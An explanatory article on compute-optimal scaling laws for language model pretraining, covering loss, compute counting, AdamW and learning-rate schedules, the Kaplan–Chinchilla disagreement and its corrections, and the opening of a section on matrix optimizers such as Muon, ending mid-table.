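# Compute-optimal scaling laws for language model pretraining and how the choice of optimizer shifts them

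## Background: pretraining loss, compute and the settings of an optimizer

A scaling law for language models is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs and use it to predict the results of large ones. Developers use it to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. The prediction holds only for well-trained models, and training a model well depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model during training, and on its few numerical settings. For most of the history of these laws, the optimizer was Adam or its variant AdamW.

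### Pretraining and its loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Later stages turn the pretrained model into an assistant. According to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), pretraining accounted for over 95% of the cost of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model from the end of 2024.

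The measure of success is the cross-entropy loss. Over a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A loss of 3 nats means that the correct token typically gets a probability of $e^{-3}$, or 5%, so the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The vocabulary that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had 50,257 tokens, and blind guessing among them would score 10.8 nats. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. The lowest possible loss is the entropy rate of the text, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of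 natural language* (2026) sets out. Loss values also depend on the vocabulary and the test text, so a comparison between two models makes sense only when both are the same.

Developers want to know the final loss of a large run before they pay for it, because they can't afford to repeat the run with better settings. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this as the main reason for its work on prediction. The company fitted a curve to runs that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without looking at any partial results, the company accurately forecast the final loss on a collection of its own code.

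### Parameters, tokens and compute

Let $N$ be the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $C$ the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Each of the $K$ training steps processes a batch of $M$ tokens and then updates the parameters once, so $D = MK$.

The usual estimate of compute, $C = 6ND$, comes from counting arithmetic operations. Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. In the forward pass, which produces the predictions, the model multiplies each weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations per weight per token. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. This takes 4 more operations per weight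 per token, because every matrix requires two products of the same size: one for the gradient with respect to its weights, and another for the gradient with respect to its inputs, which earlier layers need for their own gradients. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* goes through this count matrix by matrix, and the research group Epoch AI also estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass for deep networks with large batches.

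For example, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes $6 \times 10^9 \times 2\times10^{10} = 1.2\times10^{20}$ operations. With half a million tokens per batch, the run has 40,000 steps.

The estimate leaves out the compute used by attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another. According to Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention adds a fraction of roughly (context length)/$12d$ to the total in a transformer of standard shape, where $d$ is the network's width. For a context of 4,096 tokens, that fraction is a third at width 1,024 and 4% at width 8,192. The estimate is therefore least accurate for small models, which researchers use to fit scaling laws.

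### The AdamW update

Once the backward pass has produced the gradient $g_t$ for the batch at step $t$, the optimizer turns it into a change in the weights $w$. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. In the form now usual, it treats every weight separately and begins each step by updating two running averages:

$$m \leftarrow m + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m), \qquad v \leftarrow v + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v).$$

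Both averages start at zero and are too small early on, so AdamW enlarges them:

$$\hat m = \frac{m}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

It then shrinks the weight slightly and moves it against the averaged gradient:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

The momentum $m$ is a running average of recent gradients, and $\beta_1$ determines how many steps it covers, roughly the last 10 at $\beta_1 = 0.9$. The second moment $v$ is a running average of squared gradients, covering about 50 steps at $\beta_2 = 0.98$ and 1,000 at $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

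The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ makes that size nearly independent of the gradient's scale. If a weight has the same gradient $g$ at every step, then $\hat m = g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v} = |g|$, so the weight moves by $\eta$ each time, whether $g$ is 0.001 or 1000. If the gradient instead flips sign at random, $\hat m$ averages towards zero but $\sqrt{\hat v}$ does not, so the weight moves much less.

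Weight decay $\lambda$ pulls every weight towards zero. In one tuned configuration from Wen and colleagues, $\eta$ peaks at 0.008 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, so each step at the peak removes 0.08% of a weight. A weight that received no gradient would halve in about 870 such steps. AdamW applies this decay separately from the gradient, hence the "W". Earlier implementations of Adam added $\lambda w$ to $g_t$, and the division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ then weakened the decay for weights with large gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter also kept the decay independent of the base learning rate. The usual form instead multiplies it by $\eta$, so doubling the learning rate also doubles the decay. Some papers avoid the ambiguity by giving the fraction removed per step directly, which they call independent weight decay.

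### Gradient noise

The gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the true gradient $G$, the one that all the text together would give. The variance of the estimate falls as $1/M$. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out what this noise costs. For a single step of plain gradient descent, which moves the weights by $-\eta$ times the batch gradient, the expected change in loss is approximately

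$$-\eta\,|G|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\left(G^\top H G + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{M}\right),$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the loss and $\Sigma$ the covariance of gradients from single examples. The gain grows with $\eta$ and the penalty with $\eta^2$, and noise enters only through the penalty. Minimizing over $\eta$ gives a best step of

$$\eta_{\text{best}} = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{1 + M_{\text{noise}}/M}, \qquad M_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top H G},$$

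with $\eta_{\max}$ the best step for a noiseless gradient. The progress from that step shrinks by the same factor. When the batch is far below the noise scale $M_{\text{noise}}$, the update is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. Far above it, doubling the batch buys almost nothing. The derivation rests on assumptions that its authors themselves call unfounded, but they found the equations a helpful guide for Adam as well.

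They also found that the noise scale rises during a run as the loss falls. So at a fixed batch size, noise makes up a growing share of each update, which is one reason to use smaller steps late in training.

### Warmup and decay of the learning rate

In practice $\eta_t$ follows a schedule, which nearly always begins with warmup, a linear rise from zero to the peak value. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) reports that by far the main benefit of warmup is letting the network tolerate a higher peak, and that for a given peak a longer warmup adds little. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, agree only for modest peaks. They varied peak and warmup together on models of 60 to 350 million parameters, holding the rate constant after warmup, and their best runs spent 23% to 39% of 128,000 steps warming up. With warmup capped at 1,000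 steps, some learning rates that work well with a longer warmup performed poorly. A search that fixes the warmup in advance can therefore settle on the wrong learning rate.

After warmup, the classic choice is cosine decay. With $K_w$ warmup steps,

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-K_w)}{K-K_w}\right),$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ now stands for the peak rate and $\eta_{\min}$, often zero, for the final one. The formula contains $K$, so a developer must fix the length of the run at the start. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, trained a 36-million-parameter model for four different lengths and each time got the lowest loss from the cosine that ended exactly with the run.

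MiniCPM proposed the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, which keeps the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase. The weights move less in that phase than before, yet the loss drops sharply, to the level of a comparable run with a cosine schedule or below. Developers can branch off a decay phase from any saved point, so one long stable run can serve many training lengths, and scaling studies need much less compute.

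The necessary length of the decay is less settled. Hu and colleagues found that 10% of the tokens was enough and 2.5% was too little. In *IMU-1* (2026), a study of efficient training for small models, a 20% decay matched cosine at a loss of 3.125, while a 10% decay ended at 3.234, which is oddly worse than the 3.188 reached with no decay at all. All the losses in the comparison are multiples of 1/64 to the precision given, which suggests rounding, so the match with cosine is probably accurate only to about half a percent.

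With either schedule, a loss from the middle of a run is not comparable with a final loss because the learning rate has not yet come down, so a scaling law must be fitted to the losses of finished runs.

### Power laws, and what a small difference in loss is worth

A power law has the form $y = a x^{-k}$. Doubling $x$ always multiplies $y$ by the same factor, $2^{-k}$. Taking logarithms gives $\log y = \log a - k\log x$, so on log-log axes the curve is a straight line of slope $-k$, which is easy to extend.

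Kaplan and colleagues found lines of this kind over many orders of magnitude, with small exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Halving the loss through compute alone would take about a million times as much compute ($2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$).

Because the exponent is small, even a slight reduction in loss takes a large increase in compute. If $L \propto C^{-0.05}$, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute $1/0.05 = 20$ times as large. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to equate a 2% difference in loss with a 40% difference in compute. The rule is exact only for tiny changes. Under the power law, a 2% lower loss takes $0.98^{-20} \approx 1.5$ times the compute.

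| Factor in compute | Reduction in loss | Reduction from a loss of 3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5% | 0.014 |
| 1.4 | 1.7% | 0.050 |
| 1.5 | 2.0% | 0.060 |
| 2 | 3.4% | 0.102 |

The exponent depends on how one fits the curve. Since loss cannot fall to zero, many laws add a floor, $L = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, and then only the excess $L - L_\infty$ follows a power law. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects exponents from ten earlier studies. Pure power laws nearly all give about 0.05, while the Chinchilla law, which has a floor of 1.69 nats, gives 0.154 for the excess. These values are compatible because the exponent for the total loss is the exponent for the excess multiplied by the excess's share of the loss. At a loss of 2.5 nats the excess is 0.81, and $0.154 \times 0.81/2.5$ is 0.05. At a loss of 2.0 the same calculation gives 0.024,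 so lowering the loss by 2% takes more than twice the compute. The exponent also depends on how compute is counted. The same paper's AdamW runs gave 0.065 without the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and 0.074 with them.

An error in the exponent affects the predicted loss more the further the forecast extrapolates. Over a factor of 10,000 in compute, an error of 0.002 shifts the predicted loss by 1.9%, which by the rule above is again equivalent to a difference of nearly 40% in compute.

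Poor optimizer settings can also waste compute. In one tuning example, Wen and colleagues lowered the loss of an AdamW run from 3.298 to 3.263 by using a longer warmup and a smaller batch. The drop is only about 1%, but at a scaling exponent of 0.05, getting it without changing the settings would take about 24% more compute. They also found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model could double the speed of training. AdamW's best learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size all shifted with the size of the model or the amount of data, so values from a small run can't be assumed to suit a larger one.

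Searching for the best settings at full size takes too much compute, so we need to know how they should change as $N$ and $D$ grow. We also need to know what changes when a well-tuned AdamW is replaced with an optimizer such as Muon or SOAP, which transforms the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once.

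## Dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens

With compute fixed at $C = 6ND$, increasing the number of parameters $N$ reduces the number of training tokens $D$. A model that is too large has to stop training early, and one that is too small lacks capacity, so the best size $N^*(C)$, with its matching number of tokens $D^*(C)$, lies in between. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that $N^* \propto C^{0.73}$ and $D^* \propto C^{0.27}$. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimated that both exponents are close to 0.5. With ten times the compute, the 2020 exponents imply a model 5.4 times as large trained on 1.9 times as many tokens, while the 2022 exponents imply increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

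### The 2020 estimate

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Nearly all the runs used the Adam optimizer, batches of $2^{19}$ (524,288) tokens, a 3,000-step warmup, and a cosine decay that would reach zero after 250,000 steps, or 131 billion tokens. To find the best model size for a small compute budget, they compared losses partway through these long runs. The raw exponent for $N^*$ was 0.88. Because batches of half a million tokens waste compute on small models, they then used the theory of gradient noise to estimate how much compute each result would have needed with small batches, which lowered the exponent to 0.73.

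"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) recommended training very large models and stopping at about 10% above the loss they would eventually reach. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of the lowest loss it can reach, this gets the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters and 65% less compute, according to the paper's formulas.

They also noticed that their laws conflict at large scale. Avoiding overfitting requires data to grow as $C^{0.54}$, but under their allocation it grows only as $C^{0.27}$. The conflict appears at around $10^{24}$ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and they concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point. Developers soon reached that scale. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, or between one and two tokens per parameter.

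### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models in their analysis had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million. They also matched the cosine learning-rate schedule to the length of each run.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the allocation in three ways. The training-curve method ran each model size with four schedules whose lengths spanned a factor of 16, smoothed the loss curves, and selected the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 values of compute. A power law fitted to the selected runs has an exponent of 0.50 for $N^*$.

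The IsoFLOP method uses only final losses. For each of nine compute budgets between $6\times10^{18}$ and $3\times10^{21}$ operations, models of many sizes were trained, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. The final losses for each budget form a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size, and a fitted parabola locates the lowest point. Across the nine budgets, the model size at the lowest point grows as compute raised to the power 0.49.

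The parametric method fits one formula, the Chinchilla law, to all the final losses together:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

Here $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, $A/N^\alpha$ is the penalty for using a finite model, and $B/D^\beta$ is the penalty for training it on finite data. The five fitted constants minimize the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. The Huber loss grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones, so a few outlying runs can't dominate the fit. Under the fitted formula, the optimal parameter count grows as compute to the power 0.46.

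All three methods implied that Gopher was far too large for its compute budget and should have had 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used the same budget to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. This comparison did not isolate the effect of the allocation, because Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of Adam and kept a more precise copy of its weights. In a trial with 680 million parameters, these changes alone gave a clearly lower loss. A smaller, better-controlled comparison used $10^{21}$ operations and the same batch size and learning rate for both models. The model with 2.8 billion parameters ended with a lower loss than the one with 4.74 billion, roughly the size that the 2020 law recommended.

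### Solving for the optimum

The Chinchilla law is convenient because we can find its optimum by hand. Substituting $D = C/6N$ gives the loss as a function of $N$ alone:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{-\beta} N^{\beta}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by $N$ gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^\alpha} = \frac{\beta B}{D^\beta}.$$

So at the optimum, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for $N$, and then using $D = C/6N$ again, gives

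$$N^* = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}.$$

The exponents depend only on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\alpha = \beta$, $N^*$ and $D^*$ both grow as $\sqrt C$, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale. If $\beta$ is larger, the data penalty shrinks faster, so more of each increase in compute should go to parameters.

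For numbers, the best source is the corrected fit by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*: $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. Take a budget of $C = 6\times10^{21}$, so that $C/6 = 10^{21}$:

$$G = \left(\frac{0.3478 \times 482.01}{0.3658\times 2085.43}\right)^{1/0.7136} = 0.2198^{1.401} \approx 0.120,$$

$$N^* \approx 0.120 \times 10^{21\times 0.5126} \approx 7.0\times10^{9}, \qquad D^* = \frac{10^{21}}{N^*} \approx 1.44\times10^{11}.$$

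The best model has about 7 billion parameters and trains on 144 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter. The predicted loss is $1.817 + 0.182 + 0.173 = 2.172$ nats. Under the optimal allocation, the part of the loss above $E$ shrinks as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, which here is $C^{-0.178}$.

The table uses the same formula to show the effect of a wrong allocation. It holds the budget at $6\times10^{21}$ operations and varies the model size. The last column gives the additional compute that a model with each ratio of tokens to parameters needs to match the lowest loss achievable with that budget.

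| Model size relative to $N^*$ | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Additional compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 330 | 2.216 | about 90% |
| 1/2 | 83 | 2.183 | 18% |
| 1 | 21 | 2.172 | none |
| 2 | 5 | 2.183 | 19% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.217 | about 95% |

The loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum. A model half or twice the best size has a loss only 0.011 nats, or half a percent, higher. Developers therefore don't need to hit the best size exactly, but the flatness also makes $N^*$ hard to measure, because small errors in the losses can move the apparent minimum a long way.

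### What was wrong with the original fit

Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $\alpha = 0.34$, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$. These constants disagree with the results of the other two methods in the same paper. At Gopher's compute budget, they imply a model of 40 billion parameters trained on about 60 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues put the implied ratio at roughly 70, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

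DeepMind never released the losses, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered them from a scatter plot. They read each dot's position from the graphics file and converted its color back into a loss, to a precision of about 0.01. This gave 245 runs. They excluded five, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and oddly high losses, and refitted the law to the rest.

They found two mistakes. Hoffmann's team had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it, which changed the scale of the objective so much that the minimization algorithm stopped before it converged. Hoffmann's team confirmed this first mistake. Their paper also rounded the fitted $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by 13% at $10^{11}$ tokens.

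The early stopping also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported an implausibly narrow error bar, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent of $N^*$ from this method. That precision would have required around 600,000 training runs. The corrected exponent is 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which agrees with the training-curve and IsoFLOP methods. At Gopher's budget, the corrected law gives an optimum of 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly the values used for Chinchilla.

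Even the corrected fit leaves it uncertain how the ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute. With $N^* \propto C^a$, the ratio $D^*/N^*$ scales as $C^{1-2a}$, so an error of 0.018 in $a$ becomes an error of 0.036 in the exponent of the ratio. When compute grows by a factor of 10,000, this error changes the predicted growth in tokens per parameter by a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

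### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with the 2020 study to its learning rate schedule. That study measured losses partway through a cosine schedule planned for 131 billion tokens, before the learning rate had decayed, so it underestimated how well short runs could perform. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a schedule longer than the run raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split between parameters and tokens.

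Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. In over 900 runs, they reproduced the 2020 result with modern transformers of 5 to 901 million parameters on two sets of web text, then made corrections one after another. The table gives the exponent of $N^*$ after each correction and the range of the best ratio across all the budgets tested.

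| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 recipe | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also matching cosine decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

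The last layer of a language model multiplies the final hidden vector by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. The 2020 study left this matrix out of both $N$ and $C$. The matrix made up about 10% of the total for the largest models here and about 90% for the smallest. On a log-log plot of $N^*$ against $C$, leaving it out moves the smallest models down and to the left by equal distances, which tilts a line of slope 0.5 towards a slope of 1.

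The 3,000-step warmup used 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size. Small models would have done best with fewer tokens than that, but they performed badly until the warmup ended, so the best small runs were longer than they would otherwise have been. As a result, the optimal number of tokens rose little as compute grew, and nearly all the added compute went into increasing $N^*$. Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one that lasts for as many tokens as the model has parameters.

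The remaining gap came from optimizer settings. With half a million tokens per batch, a small compute-optimal model gets only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues swept batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters and extended the trends to larger ones. They also had to raise AdamW's $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.99 or 0.999 for small batches, because squared gradients from a small batch are noisy and need averaging over more steps. With these settings, the exponent was within 0.6% of 0.5 on RefinedWeb, and the model size predicted for Chinchilla's compute budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

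The final experiment obtained the Chinchilla exponent with a constant learning rate after warmup, so careful decay is not needed to get it, contrary to the original explanation. Decay still lowers the loss, and by more at larger scales.

How much each correction changes the exponent depends on the order in which the corrections are applied. When Porian and colleagues used the tuned settings but kept the long warmup and the incomplete compute count, they got an exponent of 0.72, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had published after adjusting for batch size. Tuning lowers the exponent by 0.12 when applied alone, but by only about 0.07 when applied last, as in the table.

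Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, offer a simpler account, in which the way of counting parameters explains most of the gap. In transformers of constant proportions, the parameters outside the embeddings grow as $d^3$, the cube of the width, and the embeddings grow only as $d$. The total is therefore

$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{other}} + \omega\, N_{\text{other}}^{1/3},$$

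and the sizes of the Chinchilla models give $\omega \approx 47{,}500$. At $N_{\text{other}} = 10^7$, embeddings make up half the model. Pearce and Song put this expression into the corrected Chinchilla law, generated artificial training curves for 20 models in the 2020 size range, and analyzed them without embeddings. The exponent came out at 0.78, or 0.74 with the original constants. In this account the true relation is a curve when embeddings are left out, and the 2020 study fitted a straight line to its steep part. They then trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 when they counted everything and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings.

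Both teams agree that the compute count was a main cause and that learning rate decay was not, but they disagree about how much the compute count leaves unexplained. The experiments by Porian and colleagues deserve more weight on this point because they changed the warmup and the optimizer settings in real runs. Those runs used about as much compute as the 2020 study, roughly a thousand times as much as the five small models. The simulation also assumes that a law fitted to models with at least 57 million parameters holds for models with fewer than a thousand. In addition, the figure Pearce and Song tried to explain, 0.73, already includes a correction for batch size, which removes part of the optimizer's effect.

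### How poor settings bend a scaling law

Training settings that are equally bad at every scale don't distort a scaling law much. If they waste a fixed share of the tokens, so that only $cD$ of the $D$ tokens contribute, the data penalty becomes $B/(cD)^\beta$, which is the original term with a larger $B$. The exponents stay the same, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes only by a constant factor.

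Settings whose cost depends on scale are worse. Suppose that every run loses a fixed number of tokens $D_0$ to an overlong warmup. The penalty is then $B/(D-D_0)^\beta$, and its slope on log-log axes is

$$\beta\,\frac{D}{D-D_0}.$$

When $D_0$ is 1 billion tokens, the apparent exponent is double the true one at 2 billion tokens but only 1% too high at 100 billion. Fitting small runs would therefore give a $\beta$ of about 0.73 instead of 0.37, and imply that $N^*$ grows as $C^{0.68}$. The fit can still look good. In the table above, the reproduction of the 2020 recipe follows its power law with an $R^2$ of at least 0.998 but gives the wrong allocation.

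Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found the same pattern when they deliberately altered the model sizes in the Chinchilla data. Multiplying every size by a constant left $\alpha$ almost unchanged. Adding a constant between −40 million and +40 million parameters to every size moved $\alpha$ from 0.20 to 0.48 and made the best ratio drift with compute. They tried this because the sizes printed in the Chinchilla paper differ from those calculated from its own architecture table, by 7% on average and 15% at worst. These errors are close to proportional, and the best ratio stays near 20 with either set of sizes.

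Tuning at every scale also makes the loss more predictable. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at their smallest budgets and by very little at their largest. Only the tuned runs followed a power law with a floor that extrapolated well. A 901-million-parameter model trained to check the forecast had a loss of 2.943, in line with the curve. Pearce and Song found that tuning changed the allocation even in their tiny models, where the exponent was 0.58 with one learning rate for all sizes and 0.49 with the best rate for each size.

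Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could favor that ratio in the later analysis. They consider this unlikely to matter much, because their original settings already favored long runs at small scale, so retuning for long runs would gain little.

Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that Hoffmann and colleagues chose batch sizes by what they called "well-tested heuristics" and never studied the effect of batch size. Schaipp added batch size to the scaling law and fitted it to two large collections of AdamW runs. The constants for model size differed widely between the two, and in one collection the irreducible loss $E$ came out near zero, which can't be right for natural text. The likely cause is a difference in training set-up, such as the other collection's use of different $\beta_2$ values for its larger models.

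When optimizers are compared, one tuned at only one scale can appear to have a different scaling exponent. Even with good tuning, the constants are hard to estimate precisely. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) refitted the law for AdamW with one run left out at a time and got $A = 4966 \pm 4612$. The uncertainty is this large because, over a narrow range of model sizes, a change in $\alpha$ can compensate for almost any change in $A$.

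### How far the ratio depends on data and architecture

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is still a common default. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, for instance, uses it for models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. But there is little reason to expect the same number for every dataset. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixes both exponents at 1/3, not far from the corrected Chinchilla values, and writes the penalties as $c_N/N^{1/3}$ and $c_D/D^{1/3}$. The condition for the optimum then reduces to

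$$\frac{D^*}{N^*} = \left(\frac{c_D}{c_N}\right)^3.$$

Because of the cube, a dataset that lowers $c_D/c_N$ by only 21% halves the best ratio.

Measured ratios vary by about this much. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two filtered web datasets, with no clear trend as compute grows and little difference between methods of selecting the text. DeepSeek's researchers had earlier found that cleaner data favors larger models. Hu and colleagues found much higher ratios for MiniCPM and attributed them to improvements in model design since Chinchilla. Porian and colleagues doubt that explanation because their models include most of the same improvements and still had optimal ratios close to 20. In the Chinchilla study, the exponent of $N^*$ was 0.50 on C4, a web dataset, and 0.53 on code.

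The best ratio can differ more for other kinds of data and models. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) found that for text encodings of molecules it falls steadily as compute grows, though only at budgets up to $10^{18}$ operations. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the ratio depends on which parameters are counted. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) counted all of them and measured accuracy instead of loss. Accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked near 20 tokens per parameter and also depended on the share of parameters active for each token, while memorization benefits from more parameters and fewer tokens per parameter.

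The choice of formula also matters. *Skaling* (2026) replaces the Chinchilla law with one in which the effects of model size and data interact, and fits both laws to Farseer, a published grid of training runs. On models larger than those in the fit, the new formula had about a third of the Chinchilla law's error. If the two effects interact, the best ratio no longer follows from the simple condition derived above. *Neural Scaling Universality* keeps the two effects separate and reports that in the Farseer runs the best model size grows as $\sqrt C$, which would keep the ratio constant. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in formula, training set-up and fitting can change a study's conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to replicate their results.

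The smaller disagreements about the optimal ratio make little difference to training compute. By the corrected Chinchilla law, training at 20 tokens per parameter when the optimum is 10 takes only about 4% more compute to reach the same loss. Most developers of small models deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter than is optimal, because the optimum accounts only for training and a smaller model takes less compute to run. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). If the corrected law holds at that ratio, this took more than five times the compute of an optimal run with the same loss, but the optimal model would have had about 34 billion parameters and needed four times as much compute per token to run.

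## How Shampoo, SOAP and Muon compute an update

AdamW adjusts each weight using only that weight's own gradients. But most of a transformer's weights belong to matrices. A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $Wx$, and each entry of $Wx$ depends on an entire row of $W$. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon use this structure. They treat the gradient of a weight matrix as a matrix $G$ of the same shape and transform it with matrix operations before changing the weights.

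### Directions in a gradient

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into simple pieces:

$$G = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the layer's input space, the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in its output space, and the singular values $\sigma_i \ge 0$ measure how strongly $G$ connects each pair. A step along the $i$-th piece changes the layer's response to inputs along $v_i$ by moving its output along $u_i$.

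For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a single outer product of the error signal at the layer's output and the layer's input (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *A Distributed Data-Parallel PyTorch Implementation of the Distributed Shampoo Optimizer*). The gradient for a batch combines these products across many tokens, and patterns common to many tokens reinforce one another. Muon's developers report that in transformers a few directions typically dominate the updates of both Adam and plain gradient descent with momentum.

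A small example shows what each optimizer does with such a gradient. The matrix

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5.05 & 4.95\\ 4.95 & 5.05\end{pmatrix}$$

has singular values 10, along $(1,1)$, and 0.1, along $(1,-1)$. Suppose that every step has this same gradient, and ignore weight decay. The table leaves out the learning rate and the minus sign.

| Optimizer | Update | Singular values of the update |
|---|---|---|
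| Gradient descent | $\begin{pmatrix} 5.05 & 4.95\\ 4.95 & 5.05\end{pmatrix}$ | 10 and 0.1 |
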